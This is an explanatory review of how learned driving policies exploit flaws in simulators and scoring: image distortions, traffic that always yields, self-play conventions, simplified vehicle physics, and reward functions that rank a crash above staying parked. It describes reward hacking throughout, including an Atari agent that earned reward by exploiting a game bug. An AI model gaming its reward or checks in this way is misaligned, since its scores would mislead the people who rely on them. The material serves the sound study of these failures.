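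The networks relied on leaning poles, but also on the warp in synthetic images of a flat world, where nothing stands up from the road. The researchers point to pixel-level effects that people can't see, so an engineer can't rule out this kind of exploitation by looking at the images.

### Measuring the effect

To measure the problem, the team drove the same route on New Jersey's Garden State Parkway twice, once near the left edge of a lane and once near the right edge. They ran each network in simulation on both recordings. A network that steers by the road should settle in the same part of the lane both times, while one that steers by the distortion should drift left in the first simulation and right in the second.

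The researchers call this tendency "model affinity to perturbation artifacts", or MAPA, and score it as follows:

MAPA score = ½ × |(L − M) / HL + (R − M) / HR| × 100%

L and R are the network's average distances from the lane center in the left-biased and right-biased simulations, and M is the average of L and R. HL and HR are the human driver's average distances from the center in the two recordings. Distances are positive to the left and negative to the right.

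In the paper's worked example, the human drives 1 meter left of center and then 1 meter right, while the network drives 0.5 meters left and then 0.5 meters right. M is zero, and the score is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) × 100%, or 50%. A network that copied the human exactly would score 100%.

Subtracting M prevents an ordinary steering bias from affecting the score. A network that drives 0.3 meters left of center in both simulations scores zero, while one that drives 0.8 meters left and then 0.2 meters right scores 50%, the same as in the worked example. A low score rules out steering by image artifacts but doesn't show that the network drives well. The formula also ignores direction, so a network that moved half a meter away from the human's side each time would score 50% too. Engineers therefore need to look at the distances as well as the score.

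This test is much stronger evidence than a gap between simulated and real performance, which could have many causes. It keeps the road and the network the same but changes the path of the recording car, which should not affect a network that steers by the road.

Networks that Bojarski and colleagues had tuned for a high simulated score often had MAPA scores above 50%. The team then changed the training target from the path that the human drove to the center of the lane, as marked by human labelers, and the MAPA scores fell below 5%. They describe the new networks' driving on the road as excellent but don't give a before-and-after figure for it.

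The new target, the lane center, worked because human drivers wander from it, typically with a standard deviation of about 20 centimeters. When the target was the human's path, a policy could locate it exactly from the distortion but only to within about 20 centimeters from the lane markings. With the lane center as the target, the policy could locate it exactly from the markings, and using the distortion would introduce an error equal to the driver's distance from the center.

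### comma.ai's "cheaters"

comma.ai develops openpilot, open-source software that assists drivers in many ordinary production cars. By 2021, it had run into the same problem in a more severe form.

Its engineers had started with a network that predicted where a human would drive, but it didn't correct its own errors. A person 10 centimeters off-center on a straight highway will most likely keep driving straight, so the network also predicted a straight path, and small disturbances made the car drift. The engineers then trained a network in a simulator that warped recorded video as if the whole scene lay flat on the road. They made the simulated car wander and trained the network to predict the human's path from wherever the car was.

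The new network drove well in simulation but not in a real car. In training, an unwarped image had always meant that the car was on the ideal path. A real camera never produces a warped image, so on the road the network always predicted that the car was on the ideal path, and it never recovered from a mistake. The engineers called such networks "cheaters". PilotNet's networks seem to have relied only partly on the distortion, which may be why their driving got worse without failing completely.

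comma.ai's solution was to keep information about the warp from reaching the part of the network that chose the path. The engineers divided the network into a vision part, which reduced the video to 1,024 numbers, and a policy part, which turned those numbers into a path. They trained the vision part on ordinary, unwarped video, but tests showed that the 1,024 numbers still contained information about the warp. They therefore added a KL-divergence loss, a penalty that grows with the amount of information the numbers carry. On unwarped video, being able to detect a warp never improves a prediction, so the penalty should remove that ability and keep what the network needs to predict the path.

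The engineers then froze the vision part and trained a new policy part in the simulator. This version worked in simulation and on the road, and comma.ai released it as an option in openpilot 0.8.3.

Comma.ai later improved the simulator, but the policy could still exploit its artifacts. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that estimates how far away each part of the image is, moves the points in three dimensions and fills in the gaps. A pole now stays upright if its estimated distance is right. But the distance estimates contain errors, the simulator has to generate whatever the recorded camera didn't capture, and reflections and lights look wrong from a new angle, especially at night. These artifacts grow as the simulated car moves away from the recorded position, so comma.ai usually limits the displacement to less than 4 meters.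 According to the paper, the policy exploits the correlation between artifacts and displacement to predict what it should do. The paper calls this "cheating or shortcut learning". Shortcut learning is the general term for relying on an incidental cue that accompanied the right answer in training.

During training, the 2025 system also adds random noise to the output of its vision part, which limits that output to roughly 700 bits of information. If the signal in one output number has three times the power of the noise, that number can carry at most one bit, so 700 such numbers would reach the limit. By comparison, an uncompressed color image of only 128 by 256 pixels takes up about 786,000 bits.

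Goff and colleagues tested their policies in MetaDrive, which draws its scenes from scratch and so has no warped video. A policy trained only to imitate recordings returned to a good lane position in 5 of 24 tests and completed 8 of 20 lane changes. The policy trained in the improved simulator passed all 44 tests. It would have failed many of them if it had corrected its position only when it saw distortion. The result doesn't show how much the 700-bit limit contributed, because the comparison doesn't include a policy trained without that limit.

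### Vary the artifact, hide it or replace the simulator

NVIDIA's remedies weaken the correlation between the artifact and the correct output. Besides changing the training target, the team records with several cameras, typically three, at different positions on the car and picks one at random for each training example, so the same displaced view can appear with different distortions. This approach removes no information from the images, but engineers have to know which artifact to vary and what it correlates with.

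comma.ai's information limit doesn't require that knowledge, because it removes whatever doesn't help to predict human driving on real video. The difficulty is choosing how strict to make it. If the limit is too loose, information about the artifact gets through. If it is too strict, the network may also lose details that rarely matter in ordinary driving but are important in an emergency.

A better simulator can remove the artifact, but it will have errors of its own. comma.ai's second simulator corrected the flat-world geometry, but its remaining errors still showed how far the car had moved. Developers of a new simulator therefore need to check both how realistic its images look and whether its errors correlate with the right action.

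### Policies trained in reconstructed scenes

Many recent simulators use 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a large number of soft, colored ellipsoids fitted to photographs. A program can draw the ellipsoids from any viewpoint, so a pole keeps its shape when the car moves sideways, but the images get worse from viewpoints the original cameras didn't cover.

In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy by reinforcement learning in 3,968 such scenes, each reconstructed from a clip of real driving. The policy lost reward for colliding or for straying too far from the human driver's position or heading. Any of these events also ended the run, because the simulated images typically become noisy afterward, which harms training. They also list unobserved views as a weakness of the method.

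As in the PilotNet case, image quality falls as the car leaves the recorded path, and the reward favors staying near that path. Ending the run at the limit keeps the worst images out of training, but the images may deteriorate before the car gets that far. A policy could therefore learn to steer back toward where the images are clearer.

It is unknown whether the policy steers by image artifacts. Its collision rate was 8.9% in 337 scenes held out from training, compared with 27% for the best of the imitation-based systems. But Gaussian splatting produced those scenes too, so an artifact that helped in training could also help in the test.

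The researchers mixed reinforcement learning with imitation of real driving to keep the policy's behavior humanlike. One imitation step for every four reinforcement-learning steps gave the 8.9% collision rate, while reinforcement learning alone gave 14.3%. But imitation probably offers little protection against this shortcut, because in real recordings the images are clean and the human is always on the recorded path. A policy that treats a clean image as a sign to carry on will therefore also imitate the human correctly.

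The later system *RAD-2* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids drawing images during most of its training. Instead, it takes the top-down map of features that the perception network computes from a recording, and shifts and rotates the map to match the simulated car's position. A shift moves everything on the map by the same amount, so poles don't lean. To check the method, the researchers fed shifted maps to a frozen perception network. In the example they show, the car was more than 10 meters from its recorded position, and the detected vehicles and lanes still lined up correctly.

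That check shows that the shifted map keeps the information needed for driving, but the map may also contain signs of how far it was shifted. Shifting can leave empty areas at the map's edges, and interpolating between grid points blurs it slightly. Neither happens on the recorded path. The reward doesn't penalize sideways distance from that path, but following it is still useful to the policy because it kept the human driver clear of the same replayed traffic. PilotNet's reliance on invisible pixel-level effects is a reason to test whether the policy uses these signs to find the path.

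RAD-2 lowered the collision rate from 53.3% to 23.4% in simulations with shifted maps. In Gaussian-splatting scenes, its rate was 25%, compared with 28.1% for RAD. The researchers also used Gaussian-splatting scenes to train the part of the system that ranks possible paths, so the second result isn't an independent check on the map-shifting method. They report that the system felt safer and smoother in a real car, which is encouraging but doesn't show which cues it used.

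### What parking tests on real cars show

Parking studies compare simulation and reality more directly. In *REAP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained parking policies with three kinds of simulated image and kept the rest of the setup as similar as they could. They then tested each policy 20 times in a real car.

| Source of the training images | Success in simulation | Success in a real car |
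|---|---|---|
| CARLA, with hand-built 3D models | 79.5% | 0% |
| Surface mesh reconstructed from scans | 76% | 45% |
| Gaussian splatting from the same scans | 82.5% | 70% |

The simulated scores are close together and barely predict which policy will work in a real car. The CARLA policy's complete failure is clear even with 20 trials. The other two policies succeeded 14 and 9 times, a difference that could be due to chance.

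The table measures how well each policy transfers to reality, which is different from whether it exploits simulator errors. A policy trained on CARLA images may fail because it doesn't recognize a real parking garage. Li and colleagues found that the CARLA policy's maps of free space were visibly worse on real images, which fits that explanation. They attribute the smaller drop for Gaussian splatting mainly to errors in controlling the real car.

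Their safeguards include random changes to the exposure and style of the images and to the cameras' assumed positions. The critic, a second network that evaluates the policy's actions during training, receives exact maps instead of simulated images, so image artifacts can't distort its evaluations, but the policy's input still contains them. Without the random camera changes, success fell from 83.5% to 70%, but this was measured in simulation and doesn't show how much those changes helped in the real car.

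In *ParkingWorld*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) continued training the same kind of policy with human help. When the simulated car failed, the simulator returned it to an earlier point, and a person showed it how to recover. The new policy succeeded in 88% of simulated trials and 80% of 20 real ones. The earlier policy, which they retested under stricter conditions, scored 68.5% and 55%. The corrections therefore improved performance in real trials as well as in the simulator.

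These results are less reassuring for driving on roads, because parking doesn't offer the same shortcut. Both teams scanned the parking areas with a handheld device, which captures a place from many angles. The policy has to steer into a parking space, whose location has no particular connection to where the person with the scanner walked, so clearer images don't indicate where to steer.

### When a neural network generates the video

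A world model is a neural network that predicts what happens next. Goff and colleagues trained another policy in one that generates each video frame from earlier frames and the car's movement. Because the model generates every frame, including those on the recorded path, the policy can no longer find the right position by looking for an unaltered image. This policy passed all 24 lane-position tests in MetaDrive and 19 of the 20 lane-change tests.

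comma.ai then compared its two simulator-trained policies over about two months of driving by 500 users. Drivers had the system switched on for 52% of the distance with the world-model policy and 48% with the other. The company later shipped the world-model version in openpilot 0.10, according to a companion post by comma.ai's autonomy team (2025). These figures show that both policies are useful on real roads, but drivers may leave a system on or switch it off for many reasons, so the difference is not a measure of exploitation.

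When researchers instructed the world model to show the car moving half a meter to one side, the generated video showed a smaller movement on average across 1,500 runs. A policy's mistakes therefore look smaller in such training video than they are. Goff and colleagues don't report whether this affects how the policy steers.

A world model trained only on careful human driving can make a more dangerous error. Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) warn in *ReSim* that such models tend to show safe outcomes even for dangerous actions, because their training videos contain few crashes or cars leaving the road. If a policy steered toward a ditch and the generated video kept showing a clear road, reinforcement learning would not discourage the maneuver, and might reward it if it saved time.

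To fix this, the researchers added 88,000 clips from CARLA to about 4 million clips of real driving. In some of the CARLA clips, an agent chose its steering and speed at random, so the world model could learn what bad driving leads to. On 540 real scenes that were new to the model, the added clips reduced the researchers' measure of the gap between the requested and generated paths from 1.18 to 0.86. The real videos scored 0.58. The requested paths in this test came from competent human drivers. For dangerous actions, the researchers asked people to compare videos from different models, and ReSim's received the most votes for both realism and following the requested path. These tests measure how faithfully the world model responds to an action, but they don't show whether a policy trained in it would exploit the remaining errors.

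## How do learned policies take advantage of unrealistic traffic?

A policy trained by reinforcement learning adapts to the other drivers in the simulator, which are controlled by programs much simpler than people. If every simulated driver gives way, the policy can save time by pulling out in front of them, and it will score well until it meets a driver who doesn't give way. This can happen even if the policy receives the positions of other road users directly, instead of camera images, and so has no image artifacts to exploit.

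### A driver who always brakes

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) computes a car's acceleration at every time step:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (s* / s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ is the speed it would choose on an empty road, a is its maximum acceleration, and s is the gap to the vehicle ahead. The desired gap, s*, is

s* = s₀ + vT + v(v − u) / (2√(ab))

where u is the speed of the vehicle ahead, s₀ is the smallest acceptable gap, T is the preferred time gap, and b is a comfortable braking rate. In their traffic tests, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, use values similar to nuPlan's: v₀ = 15 m/s, s₀ = 1 meter, T = 1.5 seconds, a = 1 m/s² and b = 2 m/s².

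Suppose an IDM car is traveling at 10 m/s on an empty road and accelerating at 0.8 m/s² when the ego vehicle pulls out 8 meters ahead of it at 5 m/s. The desired gap becomes 1 + 15 + 17.7 = 33.7 meters, and the equation gives an acceleration of 1 − 0.2 − 17.7, or about −17 m/s². That is roughly twice as hard as a real car can brake. Even if the simulator limits braking to 8 m/s², the IDM car brakes at once and matches the ego vehicle's speed after closing 1.6 meters of the gap.

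A human who takes one second to respond would have 3 meters left and need to brake at more than 4 m/s². A distracted driver who takes 1.5 seconds would hit the ego vehicle. The ego vehicle can pull out like this among IDM cars every time without a collision, so reinforcement learning won't discourage it, and will encourage it if the reward includes progress.

A replayed car makes the opposite error. It continues at 10 m/s and hits the ego vehicle after 1.6 seconds, although an attentive human driver would have prevented the crash. A policy trained in replayed traffic learns never to rely on other drivers to brake. It also never learns that they can make room, which merging in heavy traffic depends on.

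But the IDM can also make a lane change harder in simulation than on the road. An IDM car responds only to the vehicle ahead in its own lane, so it doesn't react to a car signaling from the next lane and then brakes sharply once that car is in front of it.

### Waymax's comparison

In an early experiment, Fu, Gulino and colleagues (2023) compared policies trained in the two kinds of traffic. Their simulator, *Waymax*, starts from Waymo's recordings of real traffic. Its IDM cars follow the paths of the recorded cars and change only their speed. The researchers trained simple policies by reinforcement learning, penalizing only collisions and leaving the road. The table gives the share of runs with a collision, averaged over three training runs.

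| Traffic in training | Tested in IDM traffic | Tested in replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|
| IDM | 6.50% | 25.15% |
| Replay | 4.91% | 8.67% |

The policy trained among IDM cars collided almost four times as often in replayed traffic as in IDM traffic. But replayed traffic was both unfamiliar to this policy and probably harder for any policy, because replayed cars can't brake to avoid a collision. The policy trained in replayed traffic also collided more often there than in IDM traffic.

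Comparing 25.15% with 8.67% is fairer because both policies then face the same cars. The difference is still almost threefold, and far larger than the variation between training runs. But the simulator counted every overlap between vehicles as a collision, whoever was to blame, so some of the collisions behind the 25.15% figure may be replayed cars hitting the ego vehicle from behind.

The researchers believe that the policy overfitted to the IDM cars or exploited them. Since those cars stop to avoid a crash, the policy had less incentive to learn to avoid one itself. This inference is reasonable, but the experiment didn't test it. For example, the researchers don't report how often the policy forced other cars to brake hard.

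The policy trained on replay collided less often than the policy trained among IDM cars, even when both drove among IDM cars. This also fits poorly with exploitation, because a policy that had learned to exploit IDM cars should do especially well among them. The policy trained among IDM cars may simply have learned less, since it learned only from penalties and received fewer of them when other cars braked for its mistakes.

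### Replacing the IDM with learned drivers

Most researchers who use nuPlan's reactive mode test their planners among IDM cars. In *When Planners Meet Reality*, Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) instead controlled the cars with SMART, a neural network trained on recorded traffic. SMART predicts each car's next half-second of movement by choosing from 1,024 typical movements, somewhat as a language model predicts the next word. Over eight seconds, SMART cars were on average 0.75 meters from where the recorded cars had been, compared with 9.6 meters for IDM cars.

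nuPlan scores each run from 0 to 100 for progress, comfort and safe distances, and the score drops to zero if the ego vehicle causes a collision or leaves the road. On a standard set of about 1,100 scenarios, 13 of the 14 methods that Hagedorn and colleagues tested lost between 2 and 8 points when SMART replaced the IDM. The other kept its score. IDM traffic had therefore made planners look better than they did among more realistic cars.

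The ranking changed too, mostly among planners with similar scores. PDM-Closed, which follows hand-written rules, had tied with the reinforcement-learning planner CaRL at 93 points. With SMART traffic, CaRL led 90 to 89. A basic planner that itself follows the IDM had tied with PlanTF, which imitates human driving, at 77. With SMART traffic, PlanTF fell to 72 and the basic planner stayed at 77.

Some planners did better with SMART traffic in particular situations. The basic planner, for example, gained 9 points in lane-change scenarios because SMART cars respond to vehicles in neighboring lanes. Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that testing with IDM traffic overestimates how well planners drive overall but underestimates how well many of them interact with other cars.

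*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reached a different result. It replaced the IDM with a diffusion model, a network that generates movements by gradually removing noise from random ones. Rule-based planners then scored lower, while most planners that imitate humans scored higher. The table gives both teams' scores on a set of especially hard scenarios, before and after each team replaced the IDM.

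| Planner | Method | Hagedorn and colleagues: IDM → SMART | Peng and colleagues: IDM → diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 76 → 74 | 75 → 67 |
| IDM planner | Rules | 62 → 55 | 62 → 57 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 59 → 58 | 60 → 73 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 68 → 63 | 69 → 76 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 85 → 82 | Not tested |
| The human driver's recorded path | Replay | 69 → 64 | 69 → 86 |

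PDM-Closed beats PlanTF by 16 points with SMART traffic but loses by 6 with traffic from the diffusion model. The two planners score nearly the same with IDM traffic, so the disagreement comes from the learned traffic.

Peng and colleagues argue that rule-based planners had been benefiting from the IDM's simple behavior, and that their own traffic shows the strengths of learned planners. The last row suggests another explanation, that traffic close to the recording favors planners that imitate the recorded driver, whether or not they interact well with other cars. The human driver's recorded path, which fits the recorded traffic, scores 86 with the diffusion model but only 64 with SMART. The diffusion model controls only the cars most likely to interact with the ego vehicle, and every other car replays the recording.

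A developer therefore can't assume that a learned traffic model is better in every respect. PlanTF's score changed by 13 points when one learned model replaced the IDM and by 1 point when the other did. A lead of a few points in either kind of traffic is weak evidence that one planner would drive better than another on the road.

CaRL is a useful case because it trained among IDM cars. If it had learned to depend on their braking, it should do badly among replayed cars. But *CaRL* (2025) gives its scores as 90.6 in IDM traffic and 91.3 in replayed traffic, so training among IDM cars doesn't always have the effect seen in Waymax. (nuPlan ignores collisions that the ego vehicle didn't cause, which makes replayed traffic less of a penalty than it was in Waymax.)

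When Hagedorn and colleagues tested lane changes in dense traffic, CaRL scored 66 among IDM cars but only 29 among SMART cars. They point to the traffic CaRL trained in to explain the drop, which is plausible but far from certain. The test had only ten scenarios at that density, and several planners that had never trained among IDM cars fell even further, two of them from 61 to 0. At low and medium density, CaRL scored higher among SMART cars than among IDM cars. The researchers also describe the dense lane changes as nearly impossible once other cars behave realistically.

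### Realistic motion without realistic reactions

Developers usually judge a traffic model by how closely its cars' behavior matches that of recorded cars. In one leading test, the model controls every car in the scene, including the one that would be the ego vehicle, so it can avoid collisions by coordinating them all. In an actual simulation, a separate policy drives the ego vehicle and may do something the traffic model did not predict.

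*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,636 scenarios to test how traffic models respond when the ego vehicle departs from the recording, for example by taking a different turn, changing lanes or slowing down. A planner generated the alternative paths, and the researchers used rules and then manual checks to select those that other drivers could reasonably accommodate. Replaying the recorded traffic led to a collision in 83% of the scenarios. The researchers chose scenarios that create conflicts, so this is not a typical rate for log replay.

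The researchers then counted how many simulated cars per scenario hit the ego vehicle and were at fault. The table compares this count with the average distance between simulated and recorded positions when the model controls every car.

| Traffic model | Distance from recording | At-fault collisions with the ego vehicle, per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| CTG | 1.94 m | 0.620 |
| MTR | 2.55 m | 0.146 |
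| SMART | 0.802 m | 0.142 |
| CATK | 0.799 m | 0.143 |

MTR reproduces recorded driving less accurately than CTG, but its cars hit the ego vehicle less than a quarter as often. CATK is a version of SMART with extra training that improved its realism scores. That training did nothing for its reactions. (The difference between 0.142 and 0.143 is about two collisions in the whole test, so it doesn't show that CATK got worse.)

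When SMART controlled every car, about one car hit the ego vehicle for every 80 scenarios, compared with one for every seven when the ego vehicle followed its own path. SMART learned from recordings in which drivers had already responded to each other, and it has few examples of what they would do if a nearby car behaved differently.

Some of the points that planners lost among SMART cars in nuPlan may reflect those cars' failure to respond to the planners, although nuPlan excludes collisions that are clearly the other car's fault. A policy trained among SMART cars could also learn to avoid situations in which they react badly, or to take advantage of situations in which they yield more readily than people would.

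### Training in traffic that never reacts

One way to stop a policy from exploiting other drivers' reactions is to train it in replayed traffic, where the other drivers don't react to it. *DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt et al., 2026) trains a small network this way, using reinforcement learning. At each time step, the reward depends on how close the policy is to the human driver's recorded position and speed, with a larger distance allowed when the human was driving fast. The run ends with a penalty if the policy hits something, leaves the road or strays too far from the human's path.

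This reward makes sense only if the other cars follow the recording. Suppose the human waited at a junction for an oncoming car to pass. If the policy edges forward and a reactive car stops to let it through, waiting is no longer right, but the reward still penalizes the policy for going. With replayed traffic, the oncoming car never stops for the policy, so waiting remains correct.

The resulting planner, DriveMLP, scored 90.4 in replayed traffic and 86.5 in IDM traffic on nuPlan's standard test set. Flow Planner, the best imitation-based planner in the comparison, scored 90.4 and 83.3, and a version of PLUTO scored 88.9 and 78.1. DriveMLP's score dropped the least between the two kinds of traffic, even though it had never encountered an IDM car.

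The size of the network doesn't explain this, because the same network scored only 53.6 in replayed traffic and 32.4 in IDM traffic when the researchers trained it by ordinary imitation. They hypothesize that planners trained by imitation learn to rely on patterns in the positions of other cars that hold only while those cars follow the recording, whereas DriveMLP's actions during training affect the situations it faces next, which may force it to give more weight to its own speed and steering.

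The results support training in replayed traffic, but they don't show that it is better than training among cars that react. CaRL's published scores are higher in both kinds of traffic, and Canevaro and colleagues excluded planners like CaRL from their comparison because their rewards depend on driving rules instead of human recordings. They tested DriveMLP only among replayed and IDM cars, so the tests don't show whether DriveMLP can negotiate with a driver who might or might not give way, a skill it had no opportunity to learn. A reward tied to one recorded drive can also penalize other safe ways of driving.

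### Letting the policy drive every car

In self-play, a policy trains against copies of itself, as some programs did to master chess and Go. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to driving in a simulator called GIGAFLOW. One neural network controls every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian, up to 150 in each simulated world. It learned from 1.6 billion kilometers of simulated driving, with no human data, in less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

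Self-play replaces traffic that always brakes with cars driven by the policy being trained. If the policy learns to force its way in, the cars around it do too, and two cars that each rely on the other to yield will collide. The traffic also becomes more skilled as the policy improves.

The researchers also varied the drivers by giving each one random weights for reaching its goal, avoiding collisions, stopping at red lights and other aims. Most drive normally, but some tend to run red lights and a few drive against the traffic. Each driver has access only to its own weights, so the policy has to cope with unpredictable neighbors.

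The trained policy beat the previous best results on three outside benchmarks (CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax) without training on them. In nuPlan it had 15 collisions in 1,118 runs, and the researchers judged that none was the policy's fault. In nine, another object appeared inside the car or sensor noise made the crash unavoidable. In four, a replayed pedestrian walked into the car, and in two, another vehicle ran a red light.

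In Waymax, the policy collided in 187 of 44,097 runs, or 0.4%. The researchers attributed 104 of these collisions to the IDM cars, some of which swerved into the ego vehicle, and another 78 to scenes that began with the vehicles already overlapping or touching. They judged only the other five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. The researchers classified the collisions themselves, but even the full 0.4% is far below the 4.91% of the best policy in the 2023 experiment.

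The policy also averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents in GIGAFLOW itself, where it drives among its own copies. In Waymax, it had five avoidable collisions in 44,097 runs of about eight seconds each, or about one every 20 hours of driving. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since Waymax's scenes come from dense city traffic and its IDM cars contributed to some of the five collisions. But the gap is too large to treat 17.5 years as an estimate for any other traffic.

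Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy in nuPlan and Waymax, where the maps and starting positions came from recordings of real traffic but the IDM controlled the other cars. They describe the policy as having driven among humans, but the results show only that it can drive among simulated cars it didn't train with.

### Conventions that only copies share

Drivers depend on conventions as well as on skill. Suppose two cars meet on a street where parked cars leave room for only one. They can avoid a crash by following any shared rule, such as letting the car that arrived first go ahead. Copies of one policy trained together might settle on a different rule, perhaps that the faster car goes first. That rule would work in training, so the reward would give the policy no reason to prefer the human one. A human who arrived first might then enter the gap at the same time as a faster car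 driven by the policy.

Distelzweig and colleagues tested whether a self-play policy depends on its training partners. They trained a network about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's, with the same reward for every driver. They then put it in 1,000 busy scenes from Waymo's recordings, among four kinds of traffic. The table gives the share of runs in which the ego vehicle caused a collision, with PDM-Closed for comparison.

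| Other cars | Self-play policy | PDM-Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play policy | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| IDM | 4.0% | 1.7% |
| SMART | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| Replay | 21.2% | 3.1% |

The self-play policy caused about nine times as many collisions among SMART cars as among its own copies, while PDM-Closed's rate hardly changed. The self-play policy had therefore adapted to the way its copies drive, since SMART traffic was not much more dangerous in general. The 21.2% rate among replayed cars is less informative, because those cars can't yield and are harder for every planner.

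PDM-Closed avoids many collisions by not attempting anything difficult, but it isn't the better driver overall. It can't change lanes, and it reached its goal in less than a third of these scenes, compared with 64% to 97% for the self-play policy.

Longer self-play training gave the policy more practice with copies of itself but didn't solve the problem. Its collision rate among those copies was close to zero at every stage tested, but among IDM cars the rate stayed about ten times higher and showed no steady improvement.

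The experiment shows that the policy depends on its partners, but it doesn't identify a convention. The policy might instead rely on how quickly its copies brake or how closely they pass. Training two groups of cars separately and then mixing them would be a more direct test. If each group drives well alone but the groups collide when mixed, they have probably learned incompatible habits.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to GIGAFLOW. Its random driving styles should make it harder for a policy to rely on one kind of partner. Distelzweig and colleagues call the approach highly effective, but they didn't test GIGAFLOW's own policy. The same network drives every car, so a habit that helps both cautious and aggressive drivers could still spread to all of them.

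PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes using self-play to train the company's autonomous trucks for rare and dangerous interactions with other drivers. If the trucks learn to rely on responses that only other simulated trucks would give, the mistake would be most dangerous in those interactions.

A small amount of human driving may be enough to keep the policy's habits compatible with people's. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) keeps self-play as the main method but also rewards the policy for resembling human drivers. According to Feedbagel's summary of the paper (2026), the training used only 30 minutes of human demonstrations and produced policies that coordinate well with human drivers. Thirty minutes is far too short to include many rare events, but it may be long enough to show which of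 several workable conventions people use.

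## How do simplified physics and scoring rules reward bad driving?

A policy can get a high simulated score for bad driving because the simulated motion is unrealistic or because the scoring is flawed. More realistic physics would show that some last-moment swerves that work in the simulator would make a real car skid. But if the scoring ignores direction, a car on the wrong side of the road still gets a full score, even in a perfect simulator.

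### Turning without tires

In a kinematic bicycle model, the car's turning radius depends only on its steering angle and its wheelbase (the distance between its axles), so the simulated car follows the same curve at any speed. A real car drifts toward the outside of the curve if it enters too fast, because its tires can provide only about 8 m/s² of sideways acceleration on a dry road.

*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) uses this model in a research planner from Torc Robotics. The model's wheelbase is 4.5 meters and its largest steering angle is about 29 degrees, which gives a turning radius of 8.2 meters. At 15 m/s, that turn requires 27 m/s² of sideways acceleration, more than three times what the tires can provide. With no limit on this acceleration, the simulated car could move two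 meters sideways around a pedestrian within about 8 meters of road, while a real car would need about 15. A policy trained without the limit could learn to start swerving 10 meters away, too late for a real car.

Hajieghrary and colleagues cap sideways acceleration at 2.8 m/s² to prevent unrealistically sharp turns at speed. Their simulation still leaves out the delay between a command and the car's response, so the simulated car begins to turn too soon. The bicycle model also leaves out mass, so a full truck handles like an empty one. Because the model has no tire forces, braking hard doesn't reduce the grip available for turning, which makes braking in a bend too easy.

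Some simulators accept a new position for the car without checking that any steering and braking could produce it. Hajieghrary and colleagues encountered this problem when they limited their planner's computing time and used its unfinished plan whenever time ran out, which happened in about 12% of the steps in a 50-scenario test. The next position was usually within a millimeter of where the vehicle model would have put the car, but in the worst case it was 15.5 meters away after a step of only a tenth of a second. They corrected this by feeding the plan's steering and acceleration through the vehicle model. The planner's average compliance with safety and traffic rules stayed the same, so the jumps had not been inflating it. This planner doesn't learn, but a policy trained by reinforcement learning could learn to make such jumps more often if they raised its score.

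In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents to fly a plane in the Atari game Riverraid and rewarded them for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a simulator bug that held the plane at the start of the level while the game ran on, so they earned a high reward without flying through the level.

*When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that NAVSIM, a benchmark for driving planners, can score jerky plans almost the same as smooth ones. The planner produces a four-second path for a recorded scene, a controller steers a simulated car along it using a bicycle model, and the benchmark scores the car's movement instead of the path. The controller smooths out jerky plans before the benchmark scores them. After reinforcement learning, the average peak acceleration in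 one planner's paths rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but the simulated car's peak forward acceleration or braking rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s². When the researchers smoothed another planner's paths and removed at least 70% of the jitter in their direction, the average score changed by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Real cars also have tracking controllers, so a jerky plan may do no harm if the real controller smooths it in the same way. But Zhu and colleagues also compared two ways of moving the car in a closed-loop simulator, either exactly along the planned path or with the controller and bicycle model. Optimization improved some planners under one method but made them worse under the other. Those gains depended on how the simulator turned plans into movement, though this doesn't show that the planners relied on physically impossible motion.

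### Rewards that prefer a crash to a parked car

Even with perfect physics, developers have to decide how many points to deduct for a collision compared with a late arrival. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) developed eight checks for such decisions and applied them to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. They examined ten of these in detail, and nine gave enough information to calculate the reward for a crash.

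| Check | Problem it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Points for a way of driving, such as keeping to the lane center, instead of for results | 13 of 19 publications gave such points |
| Preference order | The reward ranks two drives in the opposite order from people | 7 of 9 rewards preferred a crash to staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more crashes than people would | All 9 accepted more than a drunk American teenager causes |
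| Loopholes | Unwanted behavior, such as driving in circles, collects reward | No catastrophic cases, one mild one in a racing game |
| Missing outcomes | The reward ignores something important, such as passenger comfort | All 10 |
| Redundancy | The reward counts the same outcome twice | No count given |
| Trial and error | Designers adjust the reward until the policy drives acceptably | All 8 whose designers described their process |
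| Incomplete description | The publication omits details such as when a run ends | 9 of 10 |

Failing one of the first five checks shows a flaw in the reward, while failing one of the last three is only a warning. Some of the judgments are subjective, especially those about which outcomes a reward should include.

The preference check compares a car that crashes halfway through its trip with one that never leaves its parking space. The original CARLA publication used a reward of one point per meter, plus a small bonus for gaining speed. By Knox and colleagues' calculation, a car that crashes halfway along a one-kilometer route earns 501 points, a parked car earns 0, and a car that arrives safely earns 1,003. The crash itself costs only about two points, nearly all of it for leaving the lane, so it matters as much as two meters of progress. (One of the seven rewards that failed this check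 was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

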